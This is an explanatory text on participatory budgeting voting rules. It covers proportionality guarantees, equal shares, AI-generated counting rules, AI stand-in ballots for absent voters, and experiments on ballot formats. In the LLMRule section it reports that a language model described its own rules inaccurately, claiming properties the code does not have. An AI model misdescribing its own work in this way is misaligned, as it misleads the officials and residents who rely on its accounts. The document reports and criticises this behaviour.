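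Equal shares guarantees that at least one member of this group gets a funded project they approved. As long as none of the four has spent anything, they have 40 between them and can afford C, so the count can't stop. If one of them spends money, it must be on a project that voter approved, since voters pay for nothing else. For groups with claims to several projects, the proof also relies on choosing the project with the lowest payment first, which keeps members from using up their shares on projects that require higher payments than the alternatives.

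Peters and colleagues prove that equal shares satisfies exact EJR under the count measure, whatever the projects cost. With scores or the cost measure, it satisfies a slightly weaker version, EJR "up to one project". This requires that some member of the group either reach the satisfaction the group can claim or be able to exceed it with one more project from T. The exact version fails, for example, when a single voter has a budget of 3 and values a project costing 1 at half a point and a project costing 3 at one point. The cheaper project offers more value per unit of money, so equal shares funds it, and the voter can no longer afford the one they prefer.

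No fast rule could avoid every failure of this kind. Even with a single voter, satisfying exact EJR means finding the most valuable set of projects that fits the budget. This is the knapsack problem, which has no known efficient general solution. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (Baharav, de Raaij and Totschnig, 2026) proves that once voters can score projects from 0 to 3, no rule that adds projects one at a time can guarantee exact EJR, even if all projects cost the same.

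### Stronger guarantees and their limits

EJR's obvious weakness is that it protects only one member of each group. Suppose the town judges the result B, C and D by the cost measure. The six supporters of A can claim 60 each, the cost of A. Voter 5 approved both B and D and so has 70, enough to satisfy EJR for the whole group. Voters 1 to 4 have only 40 each, and voter 6 has 30.

A stronger version, Strong-EJR, would protect every member, but some elections have no outcome that satisfies it. *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (Ai and Tao, 2026) gives an example with six voters and enough money for two of three equally expensive projects. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve the first project, voters 3, 4 and 5 the second, and voters 5, 6 and 1 the third. Each group is half of the electorate, so it can claim one project. But voter 2 approves only the first project,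 voter 4 only the second, and voter 6 only the third, so protecting every member would require funding all three.

Other versions change what a group must agree on. Full justified representation (FJR) also covers neighbours whose tastes differ. If the group could afford a set of projects that gives every member a given level of satisfaction, at least one member must reach that level in the actual result. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) describes an efficient rule that guarantees FJR up to one project, and the guarantee holds however the town spends the leftover money.

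The core, the most demanding of these ideas, does not require a group's members to agree on particular projects. An outcome is in the core if no group could take its part of the budget and buy a set of projects that every member likes better. Equal shares sometimes chooses an outcome outside the core. Whether any rule could always choose one inside it was long an open question, even for equally expensive projects. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that, for approval ballots, a core outcome always exists in that case. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found both the paper's rule and the proof.

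When projects have unequal costs, the core can be empty. *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (Maly, 2023) shows this for the cost measure, using an example with three voters and a budget of 15. Each pair of voters has a joint project costing 8, and each voter has a personal project costing 5 and another costing 2.

1. If the town funds no joint project, each voter has at most 7. Any two voters, whose combined share is 10, could do better by buying their joint project.
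2. The town can't afford two joint projects, so suppose it funds the one for voters 1 and 2.
3. Voter 3 must then get the personal project costing 5, or they could take their share of 5 and buy it.
4. Only 2 remains, so either voter 1 or voter 2 goes without their small project. Suppose it is voter 1, who has 8.
5. Voters 1 and 3 can now pool their 10 to buy their joint project and voter 1's small one. Voter 1 rises to 10, and voter 3 rises from at most 7 to 8.

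In some elections, whatever budget the town chooses, some group can truthfully say that it would have done better on its own. This can happen only with three or more voters, since *A Tight Bound on the Approximate Core for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) notes that a core outcome, which leaves no group with this complaint, always exists for two. So no voting rule lets a town promise residents that nobody will have such a complaint.

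### Checking whether a result is proportional

Equal shares under the count measure is proven to always satisfy EJR, so a town that uses it doesn't need to test each result. A town that uses another rule might want to know how often its results violate EJR, which is computationally hard to determine.

Testing one set of projects is easy. An official lists the voters who approved all of them, removes those who already have enough funded projects, and checks whether the remaining voters' share of the budget would cover the set's cost. But the number of sets doubles with each project on the ballot, and Warsaw's 138 projects make about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ sets. Checking EJR is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP, an unsolved question in computer science. Limiting the number of marks per ballot makes the task easier in practice, since a group can claim only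 projects that all its members marked. A ballot with 15 marks contains at most 32,767 sets.

Skowron (2026) identifies another drawback of EJR in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*. Large groups that agree on several projects are rare in real elections, so a quite disproportionate result can satisfy EJR because few groups have a claim. A newer condition, EJR+, addresses both problems. A group needs to agree on only one unfunded project to have a claim under EJR+, and computers can quickly check whether a result satisfies the condition.

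The check considers what the supporters of a losing project would have had to pay. In the greedy result, C would have cost its four supporters 7.5 each. Each had a share of 10 but got no funded project, so they have a justified complaint. In the result B, C and D, the losing project A would have cost its supporters 10 each. Voter 1 already has one funded project, which accounts for a full share at that price, so the group has no complaint under EJR+. Skowron extends EJR+ to scores and proves that equal shares satisfies a strong form of it up to one project.

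### What proportionality costs

Money spent on a minority's project can't be spent on one that more people want. In the ten-voter example, the size of this loss depends on how it is measured.

| Outcome | Total by count | Total by cost | Voters with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (greedy) | 11 | 560 | 4 |
| B, C and D (equal shares by count, completed) | 11 | 380 | 0 |
| A and C (equal shares by cost) | 10 | 480 | 0 |

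The totals add up the satisfaction of all ten voters. Funding B, C and D matches the greedy total when satisfaction is measured by project count, but falls almost a third below it when measured by project cost. Funding A and C falls a seventh below the greedy total by cost and one project below it by count, which seems a small loss for including four more people.

The loss can be much larger. Baychkov, Brill and Peters (2025), in *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares*, calculate the smallest part of the greatest possible total satisfaction that completed equal shares can deliver. If the cheapest project costs c and the most expensive costs C, the guaranteed fraction is

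2√(c/b) − (c + C)/b.

For a budget of $1,000,000 and projects costing between $10,000 and $30,000, this comes to 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16, or 16 per cent. The formula for greedy selection, (b − C)/b, gives a guarantee of 97 per cent in the same case. Under the cost measure, no rule that satisfies EJR up to one project can improve much on the guarantee for equal shares, so the loss comes from proportionality itself.

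These worst cases require unlucky ballots. Baychkov and colleagues cite experiments in which proportional rules did much better. Their results also show why towns should limit the range of project costs. Without limits, even greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly, because funding a tiny project can leave too little money for a huge, popular one. This would have happened in Helenka under equal shares.

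Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw no comparable paradox in elections where every project cost at most 30 per cent of the budget. But capping project costs could exclude a worthwhile project, especially in a small district. They also discuss comparing the two results and adopting the greedy one if the ballots indicate that more voters prefer it. Under the cost measure, six of the ten voters in the example prefer A and B to B, C and D, so this would leave voters 7 to 10 with nothing again. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues propose a modified rule that lets a project's supporters overspend their shares within limits. It no longer guarantees EJR, but it satisfied a form of EJR+ in more than 95 per cent of the real elections they tested.

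*Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) instead has a town select some projects first and then run equal shares with the remaining money. Suppose the town selects A. If it charges A's supporters 10 each, voters 7 to 10 keep their full shares and can still buy C. If it divides the remaining 40 equally among all ten voters, those four have only 16 between them and cannot buy C. The town could truthfully describe either version as reserving the rest of the budget for equal shares, so residents would need to know which one it used.

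### What the theorems leave out

In all these definitions, n is the number of people who voted. If voters 9 and 10 stay at home, the other eight have 12.5 each, and C's two remaining supporters have only 25 between them. Equal shares funds B and stops with 60 unspent. Completion by votes then adds A, which gives the same result as the greedy rule. Voters 7 and 8 get nothing, but EJR is still satisfied, because two voters out of eight have no claim to a project costing 30 per cent of the budget. Add1U would have funded C, but EJR doesn't require a town to use it.

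The theorems also take the projects and their costs as given, so even a perfectly proportional count can't help a group if officials removed its proposal from the shortlist. Aziz and Shah limit their survey of this research to the final vote, but mention that publicity beforehand can be crucial in getting minorities to take part.

The proofs also don't establish that anyone will accept the result. Voters 1 to 4 got one project under equal shares by count and would have got two under the greedy rule. The town can prove to them that its rule satisfies EJR, but they have to judge for themselves whether that makes up for losing project A.

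## Tests on past ballots of AI-written rules and AI stand-ins for absent voters

A proof about a voting rule covers every possible set of ballots, including many that will never occur. To find out how a rule treats the ballots people do cast, researchers recount ballots from past elections under that rule. Pabulib, a public archive, holds the project costs, budgets and ballots of about 1,200 participatory budgeting votes, so researchers can test a new rule on hundreds of them using only computer time. Similar records let researchers check whether an AI system can predict how a particular person voted.

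Recounting past votes under two familiar rules shows roughly how much the choice of rule can matter. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, recounted 35 votes that the city held between 2019 and 2022. Switching from the greedy rule to completed equal shares would have moved 17 or 21 per cent of the budget to other projects, depending on the completion step. The share of voters with at least one funded project would have risen from 94 per cent to 96 or 97 per cent, or about 70 more people in a typical vote. Average satisfaction would have fallen slightly, because the majority who did well under the greedy rule would have lost a little. In Noord Oost, equal shares would have replaced one project costing €59,000 with 11 smaller ones, mostly for sports and neighbourhood meetings.

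A recount of old ballots changes only the voting rule, but residents who knew that a different rule applied might have proposed or marked different projects. Residents of Aarau did know, and Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that proposals there cost on average 48.4 per cent less, as a share of the budget, than proposals in greedy votes typically do. A recount can't show such a shift, or whether anyone would have accepted the new result.

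### How a language model writes a counting rule

Thach and colleagues built LLMRule, a system that searches for counting rules. In every rule it produces, a short Python function gives each project a priority score, and the count then follows the greedy rule, using that score in place of the vote total.

The search works as follows:

1. The researchers describe the task to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and ask for an idea in one sentence and a function that carries it out. They repeat this until they have 20 rules.
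2. A program runs each rule on a set of past elections and calculates its fitness.
3. The program picks some existing rules, favouring the fitter ones, and sends them back to the model. It asks for either a completely different rule or an adjusted version of an old one, until it has 20 new rules.
4. The program keeps the 20 fittest rules, old or new, and returns to step 3.

The search stops after 20 rounds, usually within half an hour. If the best rules stop improving before then, the program also prompts the model to write new instructions for step 3.

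The fitness of a rule f over K past elections is

q(f) = (1/K) × Σ [ω′ − θ], summed over the elections.

Here ω′ is the utility score, the total satisfaction the rule achieves divided by the greatest total any affordable set of projects could achieve. The penalty θ is 1 if the rule's fairness score φ in that election falls below a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise.

The fairness score, φ, is based on Strong-EJR, the guarantee that would protect every member of a group but cannot be met in some elections. For each set of projects that a group can claim, the program finds the group's least satisfied member and divides that person's satisfaction by what the claimed set would have given them. Ratios above 1 count as 1, and φ is the average over all the claimed sets, or over the 100 strongest claims if there are too many.

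In the ten-voter town from the previous section, one group has a claim to A, another to B and a third to C. With satisfaction measured by cost and a threshold of 0.9, invented for this example, the outcomes score as follows.

| Outcome | Utility ω′ | Fairness φ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| B, C and D (equal shares by count, completed) | 0.68 | 0.83 | −0.32 |
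| A and C (equal shares by cost) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The greedy outcome gets a fairness score of two thirds because C's supporters receive nothing and the other two groups receive everything they can claim. The penalty then cancels its perfect utility. The outcome with B, C and D also receives the full penalty, although it gives everyone something, because the penalty is the same however far a rule falls short.

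### Results on 617 real elections

Thach and colleagues used 617 elections from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, each with 3 to 25 projects. For approval ballots, the search saw only 74 small American votes. The researchers then tested the resulting rules on 133 other small votes and on 225 votes with at least 1,000 voters. The remaining 185 elections used point ballots. These are the average scores on the 225 large approval elections, with satisfaction measured by cost:

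| Rule | Utility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| LLMRule | 0.814 | 0.901 |
| Equal shares by cost, with Add1U | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| Equal shares by count, completed by LLMRule | 0.768 | 0.947 |
| Equal shares by count, with Add1U | 0.722 | 0.959 |

LLMRule is much fairer than the greedy rule on this measure but yields about a sixth less utility. Compared with equal shares by cost, its utility is 0.017 higher and its fairness 0.026 lower, so a city would have to decide which it cares about more. On the 133 small elections, LLMRule scored slightly higher on both, with 0.802 against 0.780 for utility and 0.940 against 0.938 for fairness.

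LLMRule's advantage depends on measuring satisfaction by cost. When the researchers counted funded projects instead, a greedy baseline scored 0.984 for utility and 0.967 for fairness in the large elections. LLMRule scored 0.986 and 0.941, which hardly justifies replacing a rule that needed no AI. With point ballots, LLMRule also had slightly more utility than the greedy baseline and slightly less fairness.

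Using the AI-written rule only for leftover money looks more promising. The city runs equal shares by count and then spends the remainder in the order LLMRule gives, which preserves the EJR guarantee. In the large elections, this raised utility from 0.722 to 0.768 and lowered the average fairness score by only 0.012.

### The published rule in the ten-voter town

One of the rules from the search, for approval ballots with satisfaction measured by cost, fits on a single line:

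score = √(share of voters who approve the project) / (1 + cost/budget).

| Project | Approval share | Cost/budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.505 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.487 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.484 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.344 |

The town funds B and C, skips A because only 30 of the town's budget of 100 remains, and funds D. Completed equal shares by count gives the same result. Equal shares by cost funds A and C, which does better on the researchers' own two measures. One invented town doesn't outweigh 225 real elections, but it shows that a rule that does well on average can still do badly in some cases.

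Changing one ballot makes the outcome worse. If voter 10 marks D instead of C, the score of C drops to 0.421, so A moves into second place, and B and A use up the whole budget. Voters 7, 8 and 9 then get nothing, although they are three tenths of the voters and C costs three tenths of the budget. This violates EJR. Equal shares would still fund C, because those three voters can pay 10 each.

The public can scrutinize the formula far more easily than the neural network that troubled the philosophers discussed earlier. Officials can announce it before the vote, and residents can check its results with a calculator. But giving a reason for the formula is much harder. Under equal shares, the town can tell A's supporters that most of them had already spent their money on B, whereas under the AI-written rule it can tell them that A scored 0.484 and C scored 0.487. If they ask why the formula takes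 a square root, the town can answer that formulas of this kind did well on 74 American elections.

The model's explanations of its rules are sometimes wrong. It described this rule as "a geometric mean approach" that combines approval rates with cost. A geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, but the code takes the root of the approval share alone. The description of a published rule for point ballots contains a more serious mistake. According to that description, the rule ensures that the projects with the highest valuations "are included in the final selection". The code only raises negative scores to zero, and it does so for every project whenever there are more voters than projects. Someone has to read the code, because a city that printed such a description in its voting guide would misinform residents.

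An AI-designed rule can come with a guarantee. GPT-6 Astra found the rule for choosing an outcome in the core, and that rule came with a proof. Thach and colleagues used a much weaker model and rewarded it only for scores, and they name provable guarantees as a possible extension of their work.

### Who chose the target

The language model wrote the formulas, but the researchers set the standard for judging them, with total satisfaction as the main aim. In their description to the model, they called the ballots "approval samples" and asked for priority scores that maximise the average satisfaction. The starting instructions mention proportionality only for cases where a rule with negative fitness needs repair.

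They also chose the threshold, ε, setting it at the best average fairness score that any existing rule had reached on the training elections. That score usually came from equal shares by count with Add1U, so the search took its standard of fairness from a rule that people had designed. This is sensible for an experiment, but a town might want a lower threshold, or a penalty that grows with the shortfall.

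Computing time also influenced how the researchers defined fairness. To check Strong-EJR for a set of projects, a program needs to examine only the largest group that can claim it, because if every member of that group is satisfied, so is every member of any smaller one. This shortcut fails for EJR, which requires only one satisfied member, who might not belong to the smaller group. The researchers therefore scored rules against Strong-EJR, which no rule can always meet, and an average of 0.901 doesn't show how often LLMRule would violate EJR, the weaker standard that equal shares always meets.

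The choice of training elections matters too. When Thach and colleagues trained LLMRule on invented elections instead of American ones, its utility on the 225 large votes rose from 0.814 to 0.848 and its fairness fell from 0.901 to 0.848. A city that commissioned a rule this way would be making political decisions when it set the threshold and picked the training elections. A council could debate both in public, but it would have to do so before the search starts.

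### Learned rules, shortlists and direct allocation

LLMRule at least produces a readable formula. Thach and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Roy Fairstein, Dan Vilenchik and Kobi Gal trained neural networks to pick winning projects from approval ballots. The networks needed at least 10,000 examples, many times more elections than Pabulib holds, and did not produce a rule that people could read. The training rewarded total satisfaction and the number of voters with at least one funded project. Thach and colleagues count both as measures of utility, but Nelissen counts the share of voters with a funded project as a measure of fairness.

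An AI system can also divide the money directly, without any rule. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave three open language models 24 small budgeting problems, each with 10 or 20 projects and ballots from about 75 online workers. The models saw either the votes or only each voter's age, sex and education, from which they had to guess what people wanted. Average utility was 0.67 of a greedy benchmark's when the models saw the votes and 0.68 when they didn't.

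These results do not show that votes are unnecessary, because the models were mainly bad at using them. The benchmark, which scores 1 by definition, is a few lines of ordinary code that uses the votes. One model stopped after spending $137,000 of the $500,000 budget, while the benchmark spent $481,400. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.90 with votes and 0.82 without them when the prompt framed the task as an optimisation problem. A fifth of the allocations with votes, and more than a quarter of those without, exceeded the budget or broke the required format. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but a city that has the ballots can avoid them by running a program.

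Shortlisting is a more plausible use, because cities receive far more proposals than they can put on a ballot. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could identify popular projects in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. When they asked two language models to pick the best projects, the results were close to random, and adding the previous year's winners to the prompt made the results worse. The models did better when they estimated each project's votes separately, guided by similar projects from the previous vote and their results.

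The researchers measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Without project descriptions, the best setup in each of six elections scored between 0.39 and 0.56. A tau of 0.5 means the prediction puts three quarters of project pairs in the right order. That accuracy is useful for deciding which proposals engineers should look at first, but much less useful for rejecting any. In Toulouse in 2024, a shortlist would have needed at least 140 of the 183 projects to include every project that the greedy rule funded. In Wrocław in 2017, five of 50 projects won, and shortlists from five of the six setups needed between 16 and 29 projects to include all five winners.

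Every project in these tests had already passed a human shortlist, so the tests provide little evidence of how AI would handle all the submitted proposals. Zambrano and colleagues also warn that ranking projects by predicted popularity favours the status quo, since a near copy of last year's winner scores well. They therefore recommend using the predictions only as a first ranking for human review, alongside other criteria such as diversity.

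### Ballots for people who stay away

An AI stand-in adds a ballot for someone who didn't vote, which none of the rules so far does. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 voting scenarios to see how well this might work. The scenarios are variations on five votes: three American presidential elections, a survey in Aarau about five imaginary projects, and the real Aarau vote on 33 projects. The researchers varied the ballot format, the counting rule, the model and the information about each voter.

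For the real vote, the researchers could link 505 of the 1,703 ballots to a survey that the same people had filled in beforehand. They gave a language model the project list and a description of one of these people, including age, education, political views, the types of project they cared about and what they wanted from the result. The model filled in a ballot, and the researchers compared it with the person's real ballot, one pair of projects at a time. If the person preferred the herb garden to the football pitch, for example, they checked whether the model's ballot showed the same preference.

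Agreement was 84.5 per cent in the presidential elections, about 28 per cent in the five-project survey and 5.7 per cent in the real Aarau vote. Part of the decline is arithmetic. If a voter marks three of 33 projects and a stand-in marks three at random, the stand-in will reproduce on average 3/33 × 30/32, or 8.5 per cent, of the voter's preferences between pairs. If the reported figure is a share of the voter's own preferences measured this way, the stand-ins in Aarau did no better than guessing. The same calculation for two marks out of five gives 30 per cent, close to the survey figure.

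The stand-ins' choices were also less consistent than people's when the ballot format changed. Human choices stayed 97.1 per cent consistent, while those of four of the models averaged between 71 and 76 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because in the real vote the researchers derived the simpler ballots from the point ballots that people had cast.

Yet stand-in ballots often produced the same winners as human ballots. In the budgeting tests, the two sets of outcomes agreed by 69.9 per cent on average under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method. This agreement was 31.6 per cent higher than under the greedy rule.

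*LLM Voting* (2024), by Joshua Yang and colleagues, found a similar pattern with language models that imitated 180 university students. According to Zambrano and colleagues' summary, the models predicted individual ballots poorly, and the order of projects on the ballot affected the votes. The models' overall ranking of the projects still correlated with the human one, with a tau of 0.41. In a related study, Jairo Gudiño and colleagues gave models the easier task of predicting individuals' choices between two political proposals in Brazil. The models were right 68 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

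### Why the winners can match when the ballots don't

Counting votes discards most of the information about who wanted what. If one resident wants a playground and another wants bicycle pumps, AI stand-ins that swap their preferences will still produce the correct totals, even though both ballots are wrong.

In the ten-voter town, stand-ins can restore the full-turnout result even when they get both absent voters' preferences wrong. When voters 9 and 10 stay at home, equal shares with completion by votes funds A and B but not C. Suppose the town adds stand-ins for them, and both stand-ins mark D although both people wanted C. Four ballots now support D, at a cost of 7.5 each, so the town funds D and then B. Completion spends the remaining 30 on C. The town funds B, C and D, as it would have if everyone had voted, but the stand-ins have spent part of two people's shares on a project that neither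 supported.

Equal shares is also stable regardless of AI, because cheap projects need few supporters and so tend to win whichever voters turn up. When Majumdar and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the Aarau voters at random, about 83 per cent of the original winning projects still won.

The comparison is also complicated because the two rules fund different numbers of projects. Equal shares funded 17 of the 33 projects in Aarau, and the greedy rule would have funded seven. Two random sets of 17 would share about nine projects, more than half, while two random sets of seven would share only one or two. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy rule had. The advantage of equal shares over the greedy rule shrank from 31.6 to 22.8 per cent. This control may still favour equal shares, because it keeps the most popular winners,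 which are probably the easiest to predict.

### How much of the lost result came back

To study abstention, Majumdar and colleagues removed human ballots, recounted, and then added stand-ins for the people they had removed. They defined recovery as

(agreement with stand-ins − agreement without them) / (1 − agreement without them),

where agreement means similarity to the outcome when everyone votes. If abstention lowers agreement to 80 per cent and stand-ins raise it to 90 per cent, the recovery is a half.

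Among the 252 voters who had answered surveys both before and after the vote, the researchers looked for people with low engagement, weak digital skills or low trust, traits that often go with abstention. Under equal shares, stand-ins for 94 of the 126 people with low engagement recovered up to 50 per cent more of the lost agreement than stand-ins for a random group did. The corresponding figures were about 40 per cent for weak digital skills and 25 per cent for low trust. The advantage over random groups came from an average of only 0.71 additional projects under equal shares and 0.47 under the greedy rule.

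In the five-project survey, equal shares produced the same winners with or without the likely abstainers, so stand-ins were unnecessary. A town worried about low turnout might gain more from switching its counting rule to equal shares than from predicting absent voters' ballots.

All 252 people in the sample voted, so none was a real abstainer. Most had also told the researchers which kinds of project they liked, and that information mattered most. Agreement fell by 18.1 per cent when the researchers left it out, compared with 3.5 per cent when they left out political interests. A resident who doesn't vote will probably not answer the survey either, so the model would have little more than their age and address to work from.

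The models tested are also far behind those of late 2026. The researchers collected the predictions in 2023 and 2025 from GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama3-8B. Better models may help, since the newer Mistral Large 3 usually beat GPT-4o mini in the shortlisting tests when both had results from the previous vote. But in Aarau, an ordinary neural network trained on the same personal traits outperformed the language models by only 1.7 per cent on individual ballots. This suggests that the survey answers contain too little information to predict whether someone prefers, for example, a pétanque court or a bread tour. If so, even a more capable model would need more information about each person, and the town would have to intrude on residents' privacy to collect it.

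### Whether a predicted ballot can count as consent

Part of a vote's value is that the person who casts it authorises the result. A resident who never voted hasn't authorised anything, even if an AI stand-in predicts perfectly how she would have voted. She may also have stayed away on purpose, because she thinks the vote is a sham or prefers to leave the choice to people who will use the projects, and a stand-in would then count her refusal as support.

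Majumdar and colleagues largely accept this. They don't advocate replacing people who choose to abstain, and they write that AI can't replicate the way people decide how to vote. Their proposal is for people who intend to take part but face barriers, and they want any use of stand-ins to be limited and aimed at ending the need for them. They study the practice because they expect personal AI assistants and online voting to converge whether or not anyone recommends it. Pournaras adds that abstaining can send "a powerful message for democratic change" and calls participation "irreplaceable". He describes an AI representative as software that gives advice or makes approved choices on a voter's behalf.

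The reply depends mostly on the word "approved". If a resident appoints a stand-in, can see the ballot before it counts and can change it, she has used an assistant to vote, and the objection is much weaker. The experiments did not test this, because the models filled in ballots from survey profiles without asking anyone. Such profiles also can't establish whether a person was prevented from voting or chose not to. Low trust was one of the three traits used to identify likely abstainers, and a person who distrusts the town has a good reason not to vote and an even better one to refuse a ballot that the town's software fills in for her.

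Equal shares makes the winners more stable, but it also makes consent more pressing. If a town adds 1,000 stand-ins, a model decides how to spend 1,000 shares of the budget. The proportionality guarantee then protects groups of ballots, whether or not the people they represent hold the recorded preferences.

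## Laboratory experiments with budget voters

Recounting old ballots under another rule shows what that rule would have funded, but not what the voters would have thought of it. Experimenters can ask participants what they think of a rule, and can randomly assign them different ballots or explanations, so that differences in the answers probably come from the ballot or the explanation.

In a March 2023 experiment in Zurich, Yang and colleagues asked 180 students to help divide a fictional budget of 60,000 francs among 24 projects, most of them adapted from a real vote in the city the year before. Only 16 of the students had heard of participatory budgeting. Each of four districts had one project costing 5,000 francs and one costing 10,000 in each of three categories (transport, culture and nature). Students could earn up to 20 francs extra depending on how much of the budget went to projects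 they had chosen, which gave them a small reason to vote carefully.

### Which ballots voters recommend

Every student voted on the same projects six times, using six different ballots in the same order. They then ranked the ballots by which they would recommend to a city, with 1 as the best rank.

| Ballot, in order of use | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Mark any number of projects | 4.93 |
| Mark exactly five | 3.93 |
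| Spread 5 points | 4.38 |
| Spread 10 points | 3.11 |
| Choose five and rank them | 2.31 |
| Spread 10 points over those five | 2.36 |

The students also rated how easy each ballot was and how well it captured their preferences. Each extra point for capturing preferences was associated with a recommendation score 0.89 points higher, while each extra point for ease was associated with almost no change (0.006). The easiest ballot, which let people mark as many projects as they liked, came last. Students marked an average of 10.6 projects on it and complained mainly that they couldn't show which ones mattered most.

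The fixed order of the ballots could also explain the students' ranking. Apart from two swaps between neighbours, they ranked the ballots in reverse order of use. By the fifth ballot they had already considered the 24 projects four times, and knowing their own preferences better could have made any ballot seem to capture them well. Yang and colleagues note that students didn't find the later ballots easier, but this only partly addresses the concern, because how easy students found a ballot had so little to do with whether they recommended it.

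In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) avoided this problem by giving each person only one ballot. They recruited just over 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and assigned them to one of four fictional elections with 10 or 20 projects. Some participants approved a limited number of projects. Others used a threshold or knapsack ballot, divided 100 points, or ranked every project, either by value or by value for money.

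This time the simple approval ballot did best. People learned and completed it fastest, and they rated it easier than every other ballot except the one that had them divide 100 points. They also thought it captured their preferences better than the 100-point ballot did, which is odd, because how someone divides 100 points shows which projects they would have approved. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that people may have confused expressiveness with ease, or had no alternative in mind to compare it with.

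The two experiments also compared approval ballots with different alternatives. Ranking five favourites takes much less effort than ranking 20 projects, and 10 points are easier to divide than 100. Both results may mean that voters like to show their priorities among a handful of projects but not across the whole list. The Zurich students had also tried ranking, so they could miss it when it was absent, unlike an online participant who had seen only an approval ballot.

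People may also want more from a ballot when the question matters to them. In July 2021, 120 people with an average age of 25 took part in an online experiment run with ETH Zurich's decision science laboratory. They voted on their favourite colours and on measures against COVID-19, using four ballots:

- choosing one option
- marking each option as approved, neutral or disapproved
- scoring each option from 0 to 4
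- ranking the options.

Participants rated each ballot from 0 to 4 on how far they would comply with its result and accept it as fair and as reflecting people's opinions. When they voted on colours, the median rating was 3 for every ballot. When they voted on COVID-19 measures, it was 3 for the three more detailed ballots but only 1 for the ballot where they chose a single option.

The preference for detail was strongest among people whose favourite option stayed the same from one ballot to the next. They gave scoring a median rating of 4 and choosing one option a median rating of 1, compared with 3 and 2 among everyone else. Here too, people used the ballots in a fixed order, from simplest to most complex. A single question covered compliance, fairness and representation, so a low rating could reflect doubts about any of them. The experiment did not examine how ratings changed when people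 lost.

### Whether the ballot or the turnout changes the winners

The choice of ballot usually had little effect on which projects won in Zurich, which makes voters' preferences among ballots less important to a city. Yang and colleagues counted the students' votes under budgets of 10,000 to 50,000 francs and compared the winners for each pair of ballots. Switching ballots changed the outcome for an average of 1.69 of the 24 projects under the greedy rule and 1.13 under equal shares. The main exception was the ballot with unlimited marks, because people spread their support so widely that the strongest projects stood out less.

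Fairstein and colleagues found a larger difference between the rules. Equal shares funded nearly the same projects under every ballot format, even though different people used each format. Under the greedy rule, the funded projects often depended on the format.

They then tested how turnout affected the results. For each ballot format and election, they had about 58 usable votes after removing people who couldn't answer simple questions about their own vote. A program drew 40 of these voters at random, counted their ballots under both rules, and repeated this 200 times. Under equal shares, most projects won every time or never. The greedy rule's winners changed much more from draw to draw.

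Because draws of 40 from 58 overlap heavily, the researchers also drew 10, 20 and 30 voters. They measured instability by entropy. If a project wins in a fraction f of the draws, and there are m projects, the entropy is

−(1/m) × Σ [f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)], summed over the projects.

A project that always wins or always loses adds 0 to the total entropy, one that wins half the time adds 1, and one that wins nine times in ten adds about 0.47. Entropy rose under both rules as the samples shrank, but it was almost always lower under equal shares than under the greedy rule. The greedy rule came close in only two of the four elections, and only with knapsack ballots, which require voters to stay within the budget.

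This kind of stability is not enough to recommend a rule, because a town that ignored its ballots and always funded the cheapest projects would have an entropy of zero. The version of equal shares in this test used the count measure, which favours cheap projects, and Fairstein and colleagues observe that it rarely funded expensive ones. Some of its stability may therefore have come from the projects' costs.

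The researchers also removed voters at random, which they admit is unlikely to resemble real abstention. In the ten-voter town, project C could lose its place when two of its supporters stayed at home. The results are somewhat reassuring for a town where turnout is low but evenly spread, but they offer little evidence about a vote that most tenants or night workers miss.

### Greedy and equal shares side by side

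In the second part of the Zurich experiment, students judged results instead of ballots. Yang and colleagues invented 200 voters, counted their votes under both rules, and showed students the winning projects as "A" (greedy) and "B" (equal shares), without naming the rules. In half of the design, the voters picked five projects at random, while in the other half they tended to favour one district and one category, which made the two results differ more.

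The two rules produced visibly different results even with random votes. The greedy rule funded nine projects and equal shares funded eleven, with seven in common. Equal shares funded two projects in the eastern district, where the greedy rule funded none. Students could see this at once because the table gave each project's district.

The students rated both results from 1 to 5. Average satisfaction was 2.83 for the greedy result and 3.44 for equal shares, and average fairness was 2.99 for the greedy result and 3.61 for equal shares. After the students had read an explanation, the fairness ratings were 2.97 and 3.93. The fairness gap grew from about two thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) to a full one, which is large for a survey experiment.

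Self-interest seems to explain only a little of this. Yang and colleagues counted how many of each student's five chosen projects won. Students who gained more from the greedy result tended to think it fairer, but the correlation was weak, at 0.21. For equal shares it was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers infer that people judged equal shares by how it treated the community.

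That inference is reasonable but goes a little beyond the data. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings, so personal gain mattered little to those ratings under either rule. With 180 people, the difference between 0.21 and 0.02 could also be partly chance. Satisfaction, however, rose with personal gain under both rules.

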